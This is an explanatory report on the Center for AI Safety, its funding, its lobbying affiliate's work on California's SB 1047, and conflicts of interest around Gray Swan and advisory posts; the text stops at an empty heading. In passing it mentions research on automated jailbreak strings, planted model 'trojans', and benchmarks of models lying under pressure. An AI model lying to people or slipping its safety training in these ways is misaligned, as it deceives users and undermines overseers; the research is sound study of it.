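# The Center for AI Safety: its research, its lobbying and how its science is received

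## The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022, the year Hendrycks received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. He is also president of both CAIS and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate organization that lobbies governments on AI safety. Tax law allows charities to have a lobbying partner, and many American charities do. The arrangement is more awkward for CAIS than for most because the findings it publishes as science are also arguments for the laws the Action Fund wants.

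### What CAIS does

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in the terms of use published with its *Privacy Policy* that its purpose is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI by advancing safety research, building up the community of researchers and promoting safety standards. Its first programs mostly built up that community. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile drawn from tax filings, CAIS ran a workshop that drew more than 140 papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It also ran a contest to detect "trojans", hidden behaviors planted in a model, and 70 teams submitted over 1,200 entries. A fellowship brought in philosophers to work on the field's conceptual problems.

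CAIS also runs a computing cluster that outside safety researchers can use for free. Few university groups can afford the hardware needed for experiments on large models. CAIS teaches an online course, and Hendrycks has written a textbook. The center also addresses the public through open statements and interviews.

The research has attracted the most notice, and much of it consists of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models and compare them. A typical one is MMLU, which Hendrycks and others released in 2020, before CAIS existed. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Guessing yields about 25%. The scoring is mechanical, so two laboratories that test the same model in the same way should get nearly the same number. But people have to use judgment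 to choose the questions and to explain what a score of 70% means. A score can therefore be an accurate count of correct answers and still be misleading about what the model can do in the world.

A handful of CAIS's outputs matter most for judging how its research and its politics relate:

- The Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) is a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories included hundreds of professors and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.
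- A paper written with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (July 2023) described an automated way to find strings of text that make chatbots ignore their safety training.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP (2024), is a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge thought to stand close to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.
- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2025), is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions that CAIS made with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.
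- Among the later tests, MASK (2025) measures whether models lie under pressure, and the Remote Labor Index (2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete.
- *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that large models have increasingly consistent preferences, some of them disturbing.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang, is a paper on national security policy and contains no experiment.

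### Who pays for it

CAIS began with a lot of money for its size. In 2022 it took in $6,660,060, spent $816,760 and had five employees, according to Cause IQ. Much of that income seems to have come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt company told a Delaware court that FTX had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and they asked for power to subpoena CAIS's records of the money. The request was a step towards reclaiming it, since a bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover gifts that an insolvent company made, even from a recipient who did nothing wrong. If CAIS booked the whole sum as income in 2022, nearly all of its income that year came from FTX. The payments also exceeded CAIS's total assets at the end of 2022, which were $5,943,414.

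Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then became the main supporter. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from funders' tax returns, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9,185,729 of it, about 70%, in two grants for general support. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2,505,740, but it mostly passes on money from individual donors, so the source of that money is unclear. Two smaller grants bear more directly on CAIS's independence and its research. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research, and Manifold for Charity gave $190,000 for "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs", the subject of WMDP.

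Grantable's list has large gaps. *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile by Impala, a company that sells data on nonprofits, puts CAIS's 2024 revenue at $10.2 million and its operating budget at about $7.2 million. The 2024 grants that Grantable traced total $2.3 million, less than a quarter of that revenue. Impala also mentions a 2024 grant of more than $1.9 million, but Grantable lists none that large for the year. For 2025, Impala again names Good Ventures, along with the DW Gore Family Foundation and Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give to charity, but it gives no amounts.

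### The Action Fund

The Action Fund dates from July 2023, two months after the Statement on AI Risk. In its first year it had two employees, took in $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In its tax return for that year, reproduced in Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*, the organization said it was busy obtaining its tax status and raising funds, and it reported no payments to outside lobbyists.

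The next year was very different. Siviq, another site that republishes tax data, has the Action Fund's 2024 return:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Revenue grew fivefold and spending seventeenfold in the year the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, California's bill on safety duties for developers of very large AI models. There were four employees, and nearly three-quarters of the spending went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors.

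The names of the donors who gave the $3.5 million are not public. The return has a schedule of contributors, but the law lets this type of organization withhold their names. CAIS can also withhold its donors' names, but a foundation that gives to either organization has to list the grant on its own return.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund now says on its website that it aims to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect it against AI-related threats to national security. Its priorities include chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, malicious use and international cooperation. Its tax returns for 2023 and 2024 instead give its mission as public policies that "reduce societal-scale risks", which is close to CAIS's own wording.

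The Action Fund's federal lobbying registration took effect on September 11, 2023, and its entry in the federal lobbying register shows a revision dated July 30, 2026. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a page on the volunteer reference site Longterm Wiki, lists its federal lobbying spending as $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. These totals are probably about right, but they are second-hand, and the same page has the Action Fund's founding year wrong.

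The $490,000 and the $501,237 on the tax return measure different things. The tax figure covers fees to outside lobbyists at every level of government, including California's, but leaves out the salaries of staff who lobby. The federal figure is supposed to cover all federal lobbying, whether by staff or outside firms. It is also approximate. ProPublica, which runs a database of lobbying reports, explains that organizations round each quarter's amount to the nearest $10,000 and that some include state lobbying or legal work that does not belong there. Adding the two figures would count some of the money twice. The Action Fund spent at least half a million dollars on lobbying in 2024, and more if staff time is included.

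### What the law allows

Under the US tax code, CAIS is a 501(c)(3), a charity, and the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization. Both are exempt from income tax, but American donors can deduct only their gifts to CAIS from their taxable income. In return, CAIS may lobby only within limits and may not campaign for or against candidates. The Action Fund may lobby as much as it likes in pursuit of its purpose, and may support candidates so long as that is not its main activity. It reported no campaign activity on its 2024 return.

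Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, either by putting a view on a bill to legislators and their staff (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to contact them about it (grassroots lobbying). Advocacy is broader, and a charity can say that AI may cause human extinction, or that governments ought to act, without lobbying. It can also publish a study that takes a side on a bill, provided the study sets out the facts fully enough for readers to make up their own minds and does not directly tell them to contact their legislators. So there is nothing irregular about the Center for AI Safety listing "advocacy" beside research as something gifts pay for on *Help us mitigate AI risks*, a donation page for the charity.

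There are two tests for whether a charity lobbies too much. The default "substantial part" test requires that lobbying not be a substantial part of what the organization does. Congress never set a numerical threshold. In 1955 a federal appeals court found that less than 5% of an organization's time and effort was not substantial, but in 1972 another court refused to use percentages. Lobbying by unpaid volunteers can count against the charity, and it can lose its tax exemption over a single year of excessive lobbying.

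The alternative is a spending cap, which most charities can choose by filing a short form. Only money counts under it, and the cap is a sliding share of the charity's annual spending on its exempt purposes. For a charity that spends $7.2 million a year, as CAIS did in 2024 on Impala's figure, and treating all of that spending as eligible, the sum runs as follows:

| Slice of annual spending | Share allowed | Lobbying allowed |
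|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5,700,000 | 5% | $285,000 |
| Total: $7,200,000 | | $510,000 |

This charity may spend no more than a quarter of its $510,000 lobbying cap, or $127,500, on grassroots lobbying. If it spent $700,000 on direct lobbying in a year, it would exceed the cap by $190,000 and owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $47,500. It would lose its tax exemption only if its lobbying over a four-year period normally exceeded 150% of the cap, or about $765,000 a year. The cap is never more than $1 million, however large the charity.

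The $510,000 cap is slightly more than the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists in 2024, so a charity of CAIS's size could, on paper, have paid them itself. That would have left almost nothing for lobbying by its own staff, and a public campaign for a contested bill could soon have used up the grassroots allowance. Still, at the 2024 level of spending, the cap alone does not seem to have forced CAIS to have a separate lobbying body. Room to grow and the freedom to campaign probably mattered as much.

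The Supreme Court accepted the two-organization arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983). It held that Congress need not subsidize lobbying with tax-deductible gifts, and noted that a charity could lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. The two must be separate corporations, with records good enough to show that deductible gifts do not pay for the lobbying. The same people can sit on both boards. Employees can divide their time between the two, usually with timesheets, and each organization pays for the hours it gets. They can share an office if the 501(c)(4) pays its part of the rent. The 501(c)(4) can give money to the charity freely. If the charity gives money to the 501(c)(4), it must restrict the grant to charitable work or count some or all of it against its own lobbying limit.

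On its 2024 return, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other organization. The form defines related organizations by control, such as one body's people holding a majority on the other's board, so the Action Fund could answer "no" despite sharing a president and a name with CAIS. The answer does mean that "sister organization" is a loose description and not a legal status. The return also records $98,798 in donated services and use of facilities, which tax rules exclude from both revenue and expenses, but does not list a donor. If CAIS had provided any of this, it would have had to count whatever part supported lobbying as its own lobbying.

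A research group whose staff believe their own results will want laws to reflect them. A separate organization lets them lobby for those laws without endangering the charity's tax status or using donations meant for research. An outsider may accept this and still be wary, because the people who run both organizations decide which dangers to measure and which results to publicize. They may also have business interests, as Hendrycks did in the AI security company Gray Swan. A research group that also wants a bill passed has a reason to prefer alarming findings, even when tax law keeps its research and lobbying money separate.

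## How CAIS divided research from lobbying

Hendrycks leads both organizations but spends little of his time on the Action Fund. He is executive director of CAIS, which paid him about $321,000 in 2024, according to Lucido, a site that compiles data from nonprofits' tax returns. He is also president of the Action Fund, where he works five hours a week without pay, according to the 2024 return republished by Siviq. The Action Fund also had two senior employees of its own, who worked there full time. Varun Krovi, its executive director, was once a chief of staff in Congress and is now the only person listed on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page. Nathan Calvin was its senior policy counsel. The two organizations' boards and press operations were much less separate than their staff.

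### Boards, money and offices

The Action Fund's board shrank while its spending grew. On its 2023 return, reproduced by Intellispect, the fund listed Krovi, Hendrycks, a secretary named Bri Treece, and a treasurer, Kelsey Lawler, whom Anthony Barrett replaced in December. Only Krovi was paid. By 2024 the board had only two voting members. They appear to be Hendrycks and Krovi, because Krovi's pay accounts for all the compensation reported for directors and officers.

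The Action Fund counted one of its two board members as independent. The form's definition excludes employees such as Krovi, so the independent member is presumably Hendrycks. He qualifies only because the Action Fund does not treat CAIS as a related organization, since a salary from one would also disqualify him. The Action Fund also says that a "disinterested board" must approve executive pay, which seems to leave the head of the research charity as the only person who can approve a raise for the head of the lobbying organization. But one of two votes is not a majority, which helps explain how the Action Fund could answer "no" when asked about related organizations.

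Another entry on the same return suggests a closer tie, though the reported revenue does not confirm it. The Action Fund reported that auditors had examined its accounts on a consolidated basis, which normally means treating two or more organizations as one group. It did not name another organization, but CAIS is the obvious candidate. The audited revenue it reported, $3,675,951, is exactly the Action Fund's own revenue plus the $98,798 of donated services and facilities, so it does not include CAIS's $10.2 million. Either the figures come from the Action Fund's column in a larger set of accounts, or someone ticked the wrong box.

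Payments between the two are hard to trace for a similar reason. The Action Fund made no grants in 2023 or 2024, so it gave none to CAIS. In both years it reported all the gifts it received under a general heading and none as coming from related organizations. But it did not count CAIS as related in 2024, so a gift from CAIS that year would also have gone under the general heading. If CAIS made a large enough grant to the Action Fund, it should appear on CAIS's own return, because charities must list their larger grants to other organizations.

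The staffing entries have the same weakness. The Action Fund reported that Krovi and Calvin spent no time working for related organizations in 2024, but it also reported zero hours for Hendrycks, who was running CAIS. The zeros follow from the Action Fund's answer that it had no related organizations, so they cannot show whether it shared employees with CAIS.

CAIS and the Action Fund would have looked like a single organization to a journalist. The Action Fund listed CAIS's website as its own on its 2024 return, and its current site is a subdomain of CAIS's. The press contact on *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release from the Action Fund and its allies, was the mailbox that CAIS uses for its own announcements. Requests to interview the bill's academic and Hollywood supporters went to a second address at CAIS's domain.

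The office addresses are weaker evidence of how separate the two organizations were. The Action Fund's 2024 address was 555 Montgomery Street in San Francisco, and an older Cause IQ record lists CAIS at 505 Montgomery Street. The Action Fund spent $17,540 on premises that year, which is not much for four employees in the city's financial district, but some of them may have worked elsewhere.

Neither organization appears to have published a policy on keeping research and lobbying apart. The Action Fund does report having a conflict-of-interest policy, under which directors, officers and key employees disclose their conflicts when they join. Such policies usually cover personal interests, such as shares in a company that might benefit from a decision, rather than whether a lobbyist may suggest a research topic, see the results early or ask for a stronger headline.

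### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was interested in AI risk before he had a bill on it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says an ex-girlfriend of his once explained the subject to Wiener in the senator's office. He also quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023. Alexander's account is partisan, because he and his anonymous sources backed the bill, but he says which parts are guesses.

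It is less clear how Wiener and CAIS came to work together. The Action Fund formed in July 2023 and hired Krovi that September, early enough for the bill to have been one reason for creating the fund. In its 2023 return, the fund mentioned promoting legislation but named no bill. In its 2024 return, it named only SB 1047.

The bill's two other co-sponsors were Encode Justice, an organization of young activists, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with the market power of large technology companies. According to Alexander, much of the bill's detail came from the three co-sponsors. He credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford their own. His only comment on CAIS's part is that he imagines it supplied technical expertise. That is plausible, but it does not show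 who drafted the safety duties at the center of the bill. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee also worked out a new definition of AI with Wiener and others, and later changes took account of criticism from Anthropic.

The version that went before the committee in April 2024 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Wiener's office put the largest models of the time at about 10^25, a tenth of that. Before training a model of this size, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out certain "hazardous capabilities". These included making it significantly easier to do any of the following:

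- create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- do at least $500 million of damage through a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person.

A developer that could not rule these out could still train the model, but it needed strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. The state's attorney general could sue, with penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

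Two clauses in the bill would have given legal weight to the kind of work CAIS does, though neither mentioned CAIS or its tests. One extended the bill to models expected to perform as well as the largest ones on "commonly used benchmarks". The committee's staff saw a problem with this clause and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The other would have required developers to follow best practices that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognized.

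That question comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a 38-page analysis that staff wrote for the April 2 hearing. The analysis is also a good test of how far CAIS's science was used to argue for the Action Fund's bill. The staff named the Action Fund as a co-sponsor at the start and again in the list of supporters, but they cited no CAIS experiment, paper or benchmark. They did not mention WMDP, which covers some of the same dangers as the bill.

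The 2023 Statement on AI Risk appears three times. The staff first presented it, with a footnote to CAIS, as a sign of how seriously leading researchers and executives take the risk of extinction. They then used it against Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill and had called the threats "imagined". It last appears in a letter from the bill's sponsor, which the staff quoted at length. They attributed the letter to "The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill", although everywhere else they had named the Action Fund. The confusion was useful because a senator who read that far could see that the group asking for the law was connected to the group behind the statement, which the staff never pointed out.

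I think it was fair, in substance, to use the statement this way in reply to Chamber of Progress. The claim at issue was that nobody serious feared these harms, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

Both also endorsed the bill in their own words, which the staff quoted, so the committee did not depend on CAIS for their views. The statement is much weaker support for the bill because it calls for prioritizing the risk but proposes no law. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement, and OpenAI and Google both later opposed SB 1047.

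The passages the staff quoted from the sponsor's letter also relied on other people's evidence. They cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers now needed to check whether new models could copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. These passages suggest that the Action Fund relied more on the list of names CAIS had gathered than on anything CAIS had measured.

Industry groups argued that the bill required developers to prove a model safe before training it, even though they could not test it until they had trained it. The staff replied that this misread the bill, which allowed training with safeguards in place. But they agreed that some of the duties were "arguably overly vague", and Wiener promised to keep working on them.

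Over the summer the large AI companies split over the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it cautiously after the changes. Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI at the time, and Alexander guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Opponents attacked Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan as a conflict of interest, and he gave it up.

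The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Alexander thinks this was a pretext and suspects the influence of investors close to Newsom, but his evidence is circumstantial.

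In the co-sponsors' joint release that day, Calvin spoke for the Action Fund, and Hendrycks did not appear. Wiener said the bill was the work of "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" and that it was absurd to suggest it had no basis in empirical evidence. The co-sponsors cited no study for this in the release. They relied on a long list of supporters, from more than 70 academic researchers to unions and actors, and on a claim that 77% of California voters were in favor. Alexander reports a smaller but still large majority, 62% for and 25% against, from a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

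### What each organization calls itself

CAIS says in its press releases that it conducts "research and advocacy" through technical research, policy advising and public engagement. On its tax return it gives a narrower mission of safety research, training researchers and promoting safety standards. In 2024 CAIS itself employed a policy lead at about $213,000, more than it paid any research engineer listed on the return.

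The Action Fund calls itself a "nonpartisan advocacy organization" and puts American leadership and national security first. But both of its tax returns list "AI safety and policy research" among its main programs. Each organization therefore says it does some of the other's kind of work, so readers can't rely on the organizations' names to tell which outputs are science.

CAIS further blurs the line between research and lobbying when it describes its work. In a release announcing Josué Estrada as its new chief operating officer, it listed *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security strategy, alongside its experiments on models' preferences and honesty as "groundbreaking research". Other researchers can repeat the experiments to see whether the results hold. They can judge whether the strategy is wise, but they can't test it in the same way.

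### A larger public voice

The same release describes AI Frontiers, a magazine of AI commentary that CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits, as a "flagship" communications platform. Its articles may well argue for particular policies, and readers have no reason to treat them as CAIS's findings. But Hendrycks, who chooses the articles, also leads the research and presides over the lobbying.

In 2025 CAIS sought a much wider audience. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, it introduced a former journalist whose podcast on AI risk had over 150,000 YouTube subscribers. He would make "emotionally resonant" video ads, start new podcasts, work with influencers and do grassroots organizing. He spoke far more bluntly than a research paper would, saying that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered" and that the building of such machines "needs to stop".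 Meanwhile, the Action Fund was promising lawmakers to keep the United States in the lead. These positions can be compatible if only the most dangerous work stops, but someone who heard just one of them would have a poor idea of the other.

According to *dirk's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, CAIS soon fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the danger. This is second-hand, as dirk was relying on someone else's social media post. Commenters in the thread, which was active by November 2025, disagreed about whether the remarks were reckless or CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. One suggested that CAIS was protecting the respectability that lets it attract large donors while pushing for legislation. If that is right, CAIS's standing as a research group somewhat limited its advocacy.

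CAIS later advertised for a new head of public engagement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, and in June 2026 it appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at Robinhood and Meta. Her job, according to the Center for AI Safety (2026), is to turn safety research into "narratives that reach and move audiences" outside the field. This ties publicity to the research more closely than Sherman's job did, which was to spread alarm about extinction in general. Nadhiri works from CAIS's own results, so any overstatement in her campaigns would reflect directly on that research.

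The Center for AI Safety made a bigger change the same June, when it announced a new post of president and a new body in Washington, the Frontier Security Institute (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Kim, the new president, worked on the Grok models at xAI and was previously at Scale AI, CAIS's partner on HLE. He leads both CAIS's "research mission" and its growing engagement with policymakers and national security officials. Hendrycks remains executive director.

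The institute is meant to explain advanced AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the Navy and later worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, was once acting secretary of commerce. Its first subjects, such as securing advanced models and AI's effect on geopolitical stability, are close to the Action Fund's priorities. CAIS calls it a new organization but also the "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS", a name which suggests that it belongs to the charity. If so, CAIS now has its own people talking to Congress about much the same subjects as its lobbying partner does.

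Most of this is still not lobbying for tax purposes, because it does not take a side on a specific bill. What matters is what CAIS asks for and whom it asks:

| Activity | Why it is usually not lobbying | What would make it lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Video ads and work with influencers | They warn about AI in general | Telling viewers to contact legislators about a bill |
| Essays in AI Frontiers | They give readers arguments about policy | Urging readers to press legislators to pass a bill |
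| Briefings for the Pentagon | Buying and testing AI systems is not legislation | Seeking the Pentagon's help with a bill |
| Briefings for Congress | Explaining a technology takes no side on a bill | Asking members or their staff to vote for one |

The 2023 statement was not lobbying by the same test, because CAIS did not tie it to a bill. But the Action Fund, led by the same man as CAIS, was lobbying when it quoted the statement to a Senate committee in support of SB 1047.

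## The case that the research serves the lobbying

Most of CAIS's critics argue that its beliefs, donors and lobbyists made it likely to produce alarming research, and that lawmakers should therefore discount the results. Different critics made different parts of this case between 2023 and 2026, some before CAIS had a lobbying partner. Few of them dispute its measurements.

### From researchers to lawmakers

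The fullest account of how CAIS came to work on SB 1047 is a hostile article, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), published on the technology news site Pirate Wires on July 19, 2024. Brandon Gorrell had found a podcast from that May in which Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's policy counsel, said the fund "was created partially because we were getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", and named Senator Wiener as one of them. Calvin added that a charity could not do such direct policy work, which overstates the law, since charities may lobby up to a limit. He later told the site that the fund was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". In both versions, Wiener went to the research charity first, and its leaders then set up an organization that could work on legislation with him.

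Gorrell concluded that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin answered that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". The article does not establish who drafted which clause. Gorrell had stronger evidence about Hendrycks's public advocacy. Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a detailed defense of it and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their state legislators. People who followed his account for his research were therefore also getting requests to lobby. He testified for the bill on July 2.

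Research usually reaches a legislature through journalists, committee staff and rival experts who had no part in it. They pick out some studies and ignore others, which can filter out weak work. A research group with its own lobbyists can take its studies straight to lawmakers. But Gorrell did not name a study that had reached lawmakers this way, and the Senate committee's staff had cited none of CAIS's experiments in April.

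The lobbying changed how some outsiders classified CAIS. By June 2024, the entry *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, listed the charity as an "AI Regulation Advocacy Group". The only activity it described was the Action Fund's work on SB 1047. It mentioned no benchmark, paper or computing cluster, so a reader would not have learned from it that CAIS had produced any research.

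### Choosing what to measure

Another argument is that bias can enter the research long before any lobbying, when researchers choose what to test. People who believe that AI may cause human extinction will look for dangerous abilities, build tests for them, and give those tests names that convey the danger. Lawmakers could then get a lopsided picture even if every published score were correct, and rechecking the scores would not reveal the problem.

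Researchers made similar complaints in 2023, but about the whole field. VentureBeat collected several that July, the month the Action Fund formed. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that existential threats were "often reported as fact", and that this repetition led people to believe other harms were not happening or did not matter. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University said in June that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He seems to have had CAIS's Statement on AI Risk in mind, since he complained that "now they even call it literal 'extinction'". Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, called existential risk "a fringe topic" in May.

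Hooker's description does not fit later evidence. A 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences found that over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) uses the survey to show that the worry extends well beyond people with AI companies to promote. The survey does not refute Riedl's complaint, because a risk can be widely accepted and still get more than its share of attention.

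Other critics have objected to CAIS's choice of words. In an online discussion of Hendrycks's advisory work, a commenter argued that calling a new organization the "Center" for AI safety claimed a standing it had not earned, and that the name helped Hendrycks get interviews and advisory posts. A blogger complained that Hendrycks uses "safety" so broadly, for everything from extinction to disinformation, that it is hard to oppose.

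The same objection applies more strongly to the benchmarks, although none of these critics mentioned one. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is, despite its name, a multiple-choice quiz, and the name Humanity's Last Exam suggests that people are about to run out of questions that machines can't answer. WMDP's subjects also overlap with the hazards that SB 1047 named the same year. The same people had one list of what could go badly wrong and used it for both, so the overlap need not mean that anyone designed the test for the bill. But WMDP cannot count as independent evidence that the bill had picked the right dangers, because those people chose the dangers before they measured anything.

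### Gray Swan

The most damaging charge in 2024 was about money. Gray Swan, an AI security company that Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly on July 16, when SB 1047 had passed the state Senate and was before the Assembly. Its two products were Shade, which tested AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. It had also won a British government contract, worth about £129,000, for work on safeguards and on measuring what models could do in cyberattacks.

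By then SB 1047 required outside audits of the largest models. Three days after the launch, Gorrell laid out the sequence in Pirate Wires. Wiener had approached CAIS, which then set up a lobbying organization that helped write the bill, and the bill would make developers pay for the kind of checking that Hendrycks's company could support. Gorrell wrote that Hendrycks "could stand to benefit financially from the market the bill would create".

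Hendrycks had already replied to similar accusations on X the day after the launch. He said the bill called for audits like those of the accounting firm PwC, which would check whether a developer had done what it said it did, not whether its testing was any good. He also said that Gray Swan had no "intention" or "plan" to offer such audits, and that he was not involved in any such work as an adviser.

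Gorrell called these answers "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". An auditor of that type still needs test results to inspect, and a tool like Shade could supply them. Gorrell also noticed that Hendrycks described himself as an adviser while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

Gorrell had the stronger argument. A developer that must prove it tested a model for catastrophic risks will probably spend more on testing, whoever signs the audit. It is much less certain that Gray Swan would have received much of that money, because the bill covered only a few very large developers, which could have built their own tests or gone to another company. Pirate Wires later corrected its article, which had first said that a new state agency could designate the auditors. That mistake made the link between the bill and Hendrycks's company look more direct than it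 was. Gorrell also suggested that Gray Swan might come to set safety standards for the whole industry, but this was a guess, since the company had been publicly known for only three days.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it had no position on SB 1047, that its business did not depend on the bill, and that it would never be "an AI compliance auditing company". It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

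Hendrycks says he turned down about $20 million in xAI equity. That figure is sometimes given for the Gray Swan stake he gave up, which was worth far less, so he sacrificed less than the story suggests. If his account is right, turning down the xAI equity is better evidence that money was not his motive, because he was not yet under pressure to give anything up.

His divestment did not end the links between the company and CAIS's research. Gray Swan's other founders included Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who had all worked on the 2023 paper about making chatbots ignore their safety training. Zou, its lead author, was affiliated with both CAIS and Carnegie Mellon. A paper showing that chatbots are easy to break is good publicity for a company that sells protection, whether or not any bill passes. Gorrell did not make this argument, but it bears on the science more directly than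 his did. The paper came out a year before the company's launch, so the work may simply have given the researchers an idea for a business. Even so, readers of their later work on attacks and defenses should know who owns the company.

### Advising the companies

Hendrycks has also advised AI developers, on terms that make it hard to accuse him of greed. He joined Elon Musk's xAI as a safety adviser when it launched in July 2023. He told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. He thought competition between companies was the largest source of risk, and said Musk had agreed that they "should not try to win the extinction race". But he expected xAI to become a leading developer anyway, and preferred to be there advising on safety. He was still an adviser on the same terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor page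 on a Singapore government site.

In November 2024 Hendrycks took a second post, as an advisor to Scale AI. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the post paid $12 a year, again without equity. Hendrycks joked that this was twelve times his xAI salary. He and Scale had already been working together on testing models for a year, and HLE came out a few months after the appointment. Goldman thought the appointment might also help Scale with the incoming Trump administration, because Hendrycks was close to Musk and Musk was close to Trump. Hendrycks later advised Meta too, where Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, now runs AI.

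Advisory roles like these can compromise a researcher even if they are unpaid. They bring access to unreleased models and to powerful people, and an adviser who embarrasses the company may lose both. A small example came in 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Hendrycks posted that the company had run "dangerous capability evaluations" on the model, but TechCrunch reported that xAI had not published the results. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the site that governments and the public deserved to know how companies were handling such risks. CAIS publishes benchmarks so that anyone can compare models, yet its director was vouching for tests that outsiders could not see.

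At *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, the moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). Hendrycks then called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

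CAIS's director left his posts advising Anthropic's competitors on the same day CAIS signed a statement attacking Anthropic. The timing could look suspicious, although a pause would also stop xAI's and Meta's biggest training runs and so would hardly help his former clients. His departure removes the conflict of interest from CAIS's future publications, but he held at least one of the posts throughout the making of WMDP and HLE.

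### The funders

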